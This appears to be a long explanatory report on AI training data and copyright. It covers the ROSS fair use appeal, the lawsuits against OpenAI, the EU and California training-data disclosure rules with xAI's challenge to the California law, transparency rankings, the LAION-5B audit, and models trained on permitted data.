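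ROSS needed examples of questions with good and bad answers. Its contractor, LegalEase, wrote about 25,000 memos, each with a legal question and four to six passages labelled "great", "good", "topical" or "irrelevant". To save work, the writers took many questions from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters's legal database. Westlaw's editors write headnotes, short summaries of the points of law in an opinion, and link each one to the passage it comes from. If a headnote said that a landlord who knows of a broken stair must repair it or warn the tenants, a writer could turn it into the question "Must a landlord who knows of a broken stair repair it or warn the tenants?" and label the linked passage "great".

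The trial judge found that ROSS had infringed the copyright in 2,243 headnotes. On 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Delaware and neighbouring areas, upheld that ruling. Writing for the court in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, Montgomery-Reeves (2026) called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". The court held that the headnotes were creative enough for copyright and that ROSS had used them for a very similar purpose, hoping to compete directly.

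Not everyone accepts that the headnotes deserve copyright. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticises the court's treatment of merger, the rule that copyright doesn't protect a sentence if there are only a few ways to express its idea. This criticism has some factual support, because Westlaw tells its editors to generally follow the court's own language, and there are few short, accurate ways to say, for example, that a landlord must mend a stair. The Third Circuit answered that editors still choose which point to summarise and how much background to include.

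ROSS argued that the purpose of copying the headnotes was to train a program, and that it never showed them to anyone. TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026) quotes the court's reply that this was an intermediate step and "minimally transformative at best". The finished product answered legal research questions, as Westlaw does.

The trial judge had decided two factors in ROSS's favour. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, these were the nature of the work and the amount copied, the latter because no headnotes reached the public. He still ruled for Thomson Reuters, which shows that the number of factors favouring each side matters little.

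The market factor weighed most heavily against ROSS, which had advertised itself as an alternative to Westlaw and had won over some law firms. The court also considered a second market, for text to train AI. Mills (2026), in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*, quotes the court as finding that this market for headnotes was "rapidly developing" and that Thomson Reuters already trained its own products on them. The court counted this market even though no outsider had yet bought a licence.

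Counting lost licence fees as harm can easily become circular, because an owner could claim a lost fee whenever someone copied without paying, and no use would ever be fair. Since *American Geophysical Union v Texaco*, a 1994 case about photocopied journal articles, courts have counted only fees from markets that are traditional, reasonable or likely to develop. But court rulings partly determine whether a market develops. If judges say that developers need licences, developers will buy them, creating a thriving market that later judges will take into account.

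Mills concludes that AI training isn't fair use wherever such a market exists or is emerging. That goes too far, because ROSS was also a direct competitor with nearly the same purpose. The opinion also notes that ROSS's program was not generative, since it created no new expression and only returned passages from existing opinions. Before the hearing, Jahner (2026) had noted in *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue* that the program's non-generative nature, the low creativity of the headnotes and the direct competition set the case apart from those against Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI.

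The distinction could help either side. A chatbot that writes poems, code and letters has more purposes than Westlaw, so its makers have a stronger argument that their use of the texts is transformative. But it also competes with many more kinds of writing. Kevin Madigan of the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, stresses this competition in *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*.

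### The cases against OpenAI and Microsoft

The Authors Guild and novelists including John Grisham and George R.R. Martin sued OpenAI in September 2023, and *The New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft that December. Judge Sidney Stein in New York is now handling these and similar cases together. In autumn 2026 the companies asked him to rule on fair use without a trial, and he had not decided the question as of November.

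Stein has to follow the Second Circuit, so *HathiTrust*, *Google Books* and *Texaco* bind him, while the ROSS ruling and the two Californian ones don't. He must also follow the Supreme Court's 2023 decision about Andy Warhol's portraits of the singer Prince. Warhol had based them on a photograph by Lynn Goldsmith, and his foundation licensed one to a magazine. The Court held that the first factor favoured Goldsmith despite the new style Warhol had added, because both pictures served to illustrate magazine articles about Prince.

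In a brief supporting the authors and newspapers, the Copyright Alliance (2026) argues that this decision seriously weakens the older rulings OpenAI relies on. It also lists companies that already pay for content, such as Amazon, which licenses articles from the *Times*. On the opposite side, law professor Matthew Sag (2026) argues in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* that training is highly transformative, that owners can't control the market for transformative uses, and that licensing at the scale of the internet is impossible.

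The newspapers have an advantage over the authors in *Bartz*, because the *Times* filed examples of ChatGPT reproducing long passages of its articles almost word for word. OpenAI replied that the *Times* had used contrived prompts. Sag would judge a model by what it produces under realistic conditions. That test seems right for deciding whether readers will use ChatGPT to avoid a subscription, since few readers would paste in half an article to get the rest. It is a less convincing answer to the claim that the model contains a copy, a claim that a Munich court accepted for song lyrics.

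### Reading, substitution and dilution

AI companies often compare training to reading. A person who reads a thousand library novels can write her own without owing their authors anything, since copyright doesn't cover facts, style or the general outline of a plot. Judge Alsup compared the suing authors' complaint about competing books to a complaint that schools teach children to write well.

Comparing AI training to human learning is a good answer to the claim that learning from a book is theft. But the comparison fails because the two differ in scale, as Chhabria objected. A writing course that produces 100 novelists may add 100 books a year to the market, while a program that writes a novel every ten minutes could add more than 52,000. The comparison also doesn't excuse taking the books without paying, because human readers have to buy or borrow them too.

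However, competition does not normally infringe copyright, whatever its scale. If a bestseller inspired a thousand people to write thrillers, its author could not sue them. It is also hard to connect losses from dilution to the copying. Removing one novel from a training set of 500,000 would barely change what the model writes, so the novelist's sales would fall by about as much. A model trained only on licensed and out-of-copyright books might also create much of the same competition. Sag's brief makes the related point that individual rights are poorly suited to such collective harms. Writers may well need help if their incomes collapse, but a levy on AI companies would reach more of them than lawsuits that each author has to win separately.

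Substitution is a stronger argument when the new product does the same job as the old one, but even then, copying may not cause all of the harm. If ROSS had paid lawyers to write 25,000 questions directly from the public judicial opinions, it could lawfully have built a similar search engine, advertised it at the same price and taken the same customers. The editors' labour it took from Thomson Reuters was worth something, but probably much less than Westlaw's lost subscriptions.

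### Who can afford a licence

Copyright owners point to the growing number of licensing deals as proof that developers can pay. In 2024 the publisher HarperCollins offered its authors $2,500 per book, half of the $5,000 a technology company was paying for a three-year licence. At $5,000 each, the 104,000 works of fiction in the study of women writers would have cost $520 million, far more than an English department could pay.

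Universities would presumably pay less to count words than a company pays to train a chatbot. They can also cite *HathiTrust*, and the first fair use factor favours non-profit education. Their position is weaker if they train a model that generates text and then give it away. Companies could use the free model, so a court might find that it has the same effect on the market as a commercial one.

Sag and the Copyright Alliance may both be right about licensing, since newspapers have a market for licences and most bloggers don't. If courts count lost fees only where such a market exists, most bloggers, unlike newspapers, can't demand payment.

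For newcomers, an owner's refusal to license may be a bigger obstacle than the price of a license. Thomson Reuters would not license its headnotes to ROSS at any price, because ROSS was a competitor. An owner that trains its own AI on the same material has a strong reason to refuse. Newer legal research companies supported ROSS in a *Brief of Amici Curiae Next-Generation Legal Research and Technology Platforms* (2025). The Electronic Frontier Foundation (2025), a digital rights group, also supported ROSS, together with library associations. But companies would have less reason to produce editorial work if the law let any new competitor copy it.

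Fair use also favours the rich, because a developer learns whether it applies only if it can afford to see a lawsuit through. ROSS closed in early 2021, more than five years before the appeals court ruled, and blamed the cost of the case and its effect on investors. Authors face uncertainty too, since they can't sue until they find out that a developer copied their books. A European university can read the research exception before it starts copying, whereas an American one can be fairly confident that fair use covers search and word counts but has to guess how a judge would rule on training a model that generates text.

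## Laws that make AI developers disclose their training data

AI developers seldom reveal which books and web pages they used for training. The European Union has required developers of general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of their training data since August 2025, and California has had a similar law since January 2026. Developers must describe the data under these laws but don't have to release it. Disclosure mainly conflicts with the protection of trade secrets, which are information that is valuable because competitors don't have it. Most large developers now publish the summaries required by the EU, but researchers who had assessed 38 of these summaries by August 2026 found that no developer had listed the websites it crawled.

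### What people want to find out

A novelist who wants to know whether a developer copied her novel would find out from a list of titles. A patient who once described his illness on a forum wants to know whether the post is in the training data. A researcher looking for bias cares more about proportions, such as how much of the text is in English.

Detailed disclosure of training data can help authors, but it may harm people whose private information is in the data. If a developer published a searchable copy of all its training data, a novelist could find her book in seconds, but a patient's employer could just as quickly find his post about his illness. A general description such as "social media comments" exposes nobody, but neither the novelist nor the patient could use it to find out whether their writing was included.

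### The European template

The EU's AI Act requires developers to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides the form, which developers of free and open-source models must also fill in. The summary covers every stage of training but not web pages that a chatbot looks up while answering a question.

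| Source of the data | What the developer must publish |
| --- | --- |
| Large public datasets | the name of each dataset and a link |
| Smaller public datasets | a general description |
| Works licensed from their owners | only whether there are any, and whether they are text, images, audio or video |
| Other private datasets | names if they are publicly known, otherwise a general description |
| Websites the developer crawled | the crawlers' names and behaviour, the dates, the kinds of site and the main domain names |
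| Users' data | whether the developer used any, and from which services |
| Output of other AI models | the names of models on the market, and information about any others |

A public dataset counts as large if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of its type, such as text or images. Developers must also describe how they respect opt-outs from data mining and how they remove illegal content.

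For crawled websites, the developer must list the top 10% of domain names, ranked by how much content it took from each. A company that crawls two million domains must therefore list 200,000 of them. A small company has to list only 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer, so for the same crawl it would list 1,000. The novelist's own website would probably be missing from both lists. If a chapter of her novel appears on a large bookseller's site, the site would be listed but the chapter would not.

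Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, points out that leaving out small publishers avoids negotiations that would cost more than the licence fees, but bloggers may still want to know who copied their work. The Commission recommends, but doesn't require, that developers tell the owner of an unlisted site whether they crawled it if the owner asks.

The list of domains also covers only websites the developer crawled or had someone crawl for it. Text from Common Crawl, a free archive of the web, counts as a public dataset, so the developer names the dataset and links to it. This could help authors more than a list of domains, because anyone can look up a website in Common Crawl's index. But Common Crawl regularly publishes new versions, so an author has to know which one the developer used.

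The Commission protects trade secrets mainly by not asking how much of the training data came from each source. Developers give only the total amount of text, in one of three bands: under 1 billion tokens (words or parts of words), 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more. Withholding the proportions seems reasonable, since a competitor could learn more from them than from the name of a famous public dataset. The exemption for licensed works is harder to defend. The Commission reasons that the owners already know about the deal because they signed it, but an academic whose publisher owns the copyright in her articles may not know that the publisher licensed them.

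Authors' groups wanted the form to require more detail. The European Federation of Journalists' *European Commission caves in to Big Tech to the detriment of authors* complains that the form is not detailed enough to help enforce copyright. Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* welcomes the range of interests that the form recognises but criticises its size bands as too broad.

### Enforcement since August 2026

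For the first year, the duty applied but nobody could enforce it. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reports that a search in January 2026 found four summaries, plus a similar document from Microsoft, but none from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI. OpenAI and Google had instead put very brief descriptions in the documents that accompany their models, according to Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*.

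On 2 August 2026 the Commission's AI Office gained the power to seek fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The first version of OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is dated 29 July, four days earlier. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), by the AI Accountability Lab, the Dublin research group behind the January search, shows how quickly others followed. The group's tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, has since reached 80 summaries, and also lists 46 models that the group thinks need a summary but don't seem to have one. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

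Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. More than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with EU copyright rules, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, did not name the companies but said they had not published the form or had not answered informal questions about copyright. A company that ignores a repeated request risks a fine.

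The Office has also opened a complaint tool for authors to report summaries they find inadequate. But the Office checks only whether a developer has filled in the form correctly, so an author still has to prove in court that a particular novel is in the data.

### What an author or a patient could learn

The researchers in Dublin grade each summary on transparency (whether the information is clear and complete) and usefulness (how easily people can find and act on it). Three of the graded summaries show how much the answers differ.

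A group of Swiss public institutions built Apertus, a free model whose training-data summary got an A for transparency and an A+ for usefulness. Maynard notes in *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal* that the developers report doing no crawling of their own and using no commercially licensed data or users' data. The training text came from public datasets, so a writers' association could download and search them for its members' books. A patient could also search them for an old forum post he wrote, but his employer could search for the same post.

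OpenAI's summary for GPT-5.5 got a C+ and a D+. A novelist can learn from it that OpenAI used public datasets and more than 10 trillion tokens of text, but not whether it crawled any site that carries her work. Maynard reports that OpenAI says it used data from products such as ChatGPT, but not logs of people's interactions with the model. A patient who typed his symptoms into ChatGPT would struggle to tell whether OpenAI used what he typed.

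Microsoft's document for Phi-4 got a D and an F. Microsoft answered the form's question about public data with "Microsoft follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". The section on users' data was missing. However, Phi-4 came out in December 2024, so its summary isn't due until August 2027, and Microsoft didn't label the document as a summary.

These grades, which are based on unaudited answers, measure how well a developer filled in the form rather than how much the public learns. Bria, which makes image generators, scored well partly because it reported using only licensed data, and the form requires very little information about licensed data.

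The AI Accountability Lab found the same gaps in many summaries. Most providers named Common Crawl without saying which version they used. Some, including Mistral, did not give their crawlers' names, which website owners need in order to block them. Phrases such as "may use" left readers unsure whether a company had filtered out illegal content.

Researchers looking for bias learn little from the size bands. Maynard points out that SmolLM3, a free model with only 3 billion parameters, falls in the same top band as Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The form covers languages, but a developer can list Maltese without saying whether it makes up 1% or 0.001% of the text.

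### California's law and xAI's lawsuit

California's law, Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013), applies to generative AI that is publicly available to Californians. Developers must post a "high-level summary" of their datasets covering twelve topics, according to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026). The topics include the sources or owners of the datasets, roughly how many items they contain, when the developer collected the data, whether it bought or licensed any, and whether the datasets include copyrighted works or personal information.

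The law doesn't prescribe a form for the disclosure, and it has no exception for trade secrets. It is more direct than the EU's rules in requiring developers to disclose whether their data includes copyrighted or personal material, but for a model trained on the open web the answer to both questions is almost certainly yes. A novelist needs to know whose works the developer used, and a yes doesn't provide that. The first statements from OpenAI and Anthropic described their data in broad terms and left out details of particular datasets, according to PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026).

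Elon Musk's company xAI sued California's attorney general over the law three days before it took effect. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reported that the company called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". According to AI Law Wiki's *XAI v Bonta*, xAI argues that the law is unconstitutional because it forces the company to speak, takes its property without compensation, and is too vague to follow.

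The property claim rests on a reasonable concern that disclosure could help competitors. For example, xAI might discover that transcripts from an obscure archive of engineering lectures make its models much better at physics. A competitor that read the archive's name in a public summary could then use the same transcripts without paying for the experiments that showed their value.

CAIDP, an advocacy group that supports the law, objects in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* that xAI is claiming other people's data and copyrighted works as its own secrets. This doesn't fully answer xAI, because a choice of sources can be secret even if each source belongs to somebody else. A better answer is that a high-level summary probably doesn't have to identify the archive.

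On the speech claim, the Knight Institute's *Public Needs Greater Transparency Into How Generative AI Systems Are Built* argues that governments should have substantial leeway to require companies to disclose accurate and useful facts about their commercial products. Food companies, for example, have to list their ingredients. But the comparison suggests a limit on disclosure, since food labels don't normally include the recipe.

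The vagueness claim seems to have some merit, because it's unclear how general a "high-level summary" may be. But if a few vague paragraphs are enough, the law would reveal few secrets and help few authors. Since it sued, xAI has also published European summaries for Grok 4.5 and another model, so it can't easily claim that the facts in them are secret. California may still require some facts that the European form doesn't, such as who owns a dataset.

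In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continues, because xAI had not shown it was likely to win. Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* stresses that the ruling doesn't settle whether the law is constitutional. In May xAI asked the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, to reverse the decision, which it called "flawed from top to bottom" (Moreno, 2026, *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*). Supporters of the law filed briefs in July, and CAIDP expected a ruling before the end of the year.

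### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

A yearly index led from Stanford University scores developers out of 100 on how much they disclose about their models. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, according to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). The two averages aren't fully comparable, because the 2025 edition changed some questions and added companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. But among the six companies scored every year, Meta and OpenAI fell from first and second place in 2023 to fifth and sixth in 2025. Companies again scored poorly on disclosing how they acquire data and what the data contain, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*.

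IBM came first in the 2025 index with 95 points, while xAI and Midjourney came last with 14. Yet the AI Accountability Lab lists several of IBM's recent Granite models as lacking the summary the EU requires, whereas xAI and Midjourney have both published one. How much a company tells researchers evidently doesn't determine whether it meets the legal requirement. The index came out before the EU could enforce its rules, so it can't show whether enforcement has helped.

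### What outsiders found in LAION-5B

LAION disclosed much more than either law requires. In 2022 it published LAION-5B, its index of 5.85 billion image links, which anyone could search. The start-up Spawning built a website for searching it, called Have I Been Trained.

That year *Ars Technica* reported that an artist who uses the name Lapine had found photographs of her face there. Her doctor had taken them in 2013 for her medical file. She could not have learned this from a summary that said "more than 1 billion images". But the index also gave strangers a link to the photographs, and LAION could not remove them from the website that hosted them.

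In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory published an audit that searched the index for child abuse images. He narrowed the search using LAION's scores for how likely each image was to be unsafe. He then used software to compare the images' digital fingerprints with those of known child abuse images, so he didn't have to look at the images himself. The audit found 3,226 suspected entries, about one in 1.8 million, and outside organisations confirmed 1,008 of them. Developers had already trained image generators, including early versions of Stable Diffusion, on parts of the index.

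LAION withdrew the index at once. In August 2024 it published a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, after removing 2,236 links with the help of child protection organisations. It could not recall the copies that people had already downloaded or the models trained on them.

This is a strong case for letting outsiders examine training data. A company that collects billions of images from the same web may well have collected some of the same abuse images, and outsiders can't check if it keeps the dataset private. On the European form, developers need only describe in general terms how they remove illegal content. The AI Accountability Lab noted in August 2026 that xAI's summary for Grok did not mention removing child abuse images.

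But the audit doesn't show that such an index should be public. Offenders could have used LAION's links and safety scores to look for the same images. Companies could instead let approved auditors run the fingerprint comparison on company machines and publish only the number of matches, much as a secure research platform releases only results. That would protect victims and most trade secrets, but Lapine couldn't have used it to search for her own face unless the company also accepted requests from the public.

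### Why honest developers take a risk

LAION's openness also made it easier for Robert Kneschke to find his photograph in the index and sue. The Law Society of Ireland's *AI models must now set out training-data provenance* warns that the European summaries may likewise expose developers to lawsuits. A developer that discloses more than its competitors is easier to sue, even if they all copied the same works.

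The size of the fines may not change this. Suppose a company trained a model on pirated books and expects that admitting it would cost $1.5 billion, the amount of Anthropic's settlement. The maximum European fine reaches that figure only if the company's yearly turnover is at least $50 billion. A smaller company could save money by leaving the books out of its summary, especially since it might never get caught. A developer that used only lawful sources has much less to fear from disclosure, but in the United States it may not know whether its sources were lawful until a court rules on fair use.

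One remedy is to make nondisclosure risky too. AI Law Wiki's *EU JURI Generative AI Copyright Report 2026* (2026) describes a proposal from the European Parliament's legal affairs committee under which courts would presume infringement if a developer failed to disclose its training data. The developer could then present evidence that it hadn't infringed. This would be fair to novelists, who can't inspect the data as the developer can. But a small company that kept poor records might be unable to defend itself against thousands of false claims. The presumption would work better if an author first had to show that her book was available somewhere the developer had probably copied from.

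The Commission has been considering whether copyright owners get enough information about training data. It may propose legislation in early 2027, according to MLex's *Copyright-AI licensing, remuneration, deepfakes, online piracy open for input in EU* (2026).

### Models trained on permitted data

A developer with permission to use all of its training data could disclose its sources without fear of copyright claims. Several projects have tried to get close to this, though their definitions of permission differ.

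Comma, a language model that the non-profit EleutherAI and its partners released in 2025, is perhaps the best test of how well a model can perform without unlicensed copyrighted text. They trained it on the Common Pile, a public collection of text that is out of copyright or openly licensed. With 7 billion parameters, Comma performed about as well as Meta's Llama 2 model of the same size, which used a similar amount of computing power and training data chosen with far fewer restrictions. At that scale, limiting the training data in this way seems to have reduced quality only slightly.

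But Llama 2 dates from 2023, and when Comma came out, it was already far behind Alibaba's Qwen3 8B. Alibaba had trained Qwen3 on 36 trillion tokens, 18 times as many as the larger Comma run used. Comma's developers couldn't easily catch up by adding text, because they already had to repeat some sources many times to reach 2 trillion tokens.

Apertus is larger, with up to 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text. Its developers removed pages from websites that had opted out of AI crawling, including copies made before the opt-out. They also removed some personal details, such as email addresses. The first version roughly matched Meta's Llama 3.1, from 2024, on general language tests but was weaker at mathematics and programming.

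Respecting opt-outs does not require getting permission, however, so Apertus's training data may include a blogger's posts without her consent. She could at least check, because the datasets are public.

Neither model comes close to the best models of late 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1. The companies behind those models also spend vastly more on computers and staff, so the gap doesn't prove that developers need unlicensed works. Nobody has trained two models at that scale with the same budget, one on permitted data and one on everything, so it is unknown how much performance developers would lose by using only permitted data.

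Synthetic text, written by other AI models, could make up for some of the shortage. The French company Pleias trained Baguettotron, a very small model, on synthetic text, and its training data summary has the top grade for both transparency and usefulness. But if the model that wrote the text learned from unlicensed books, the authors' complaint applies to that model instead.

Permission is easier to get for images, because stock photo agencies hold millions of them under contract. Adobe trained its image generator Firefly largely on its stock library and sells it as safe for businesses. Some photographers objected that they had agreed to Adobe's terms before anyone imagined such a use. Havasupai donors had similarly signed a form that covered more than they expected. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that about 5% of Firefly's training images came from other AI generators, including Midjourney,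 whose European summary was graded D for transparency.
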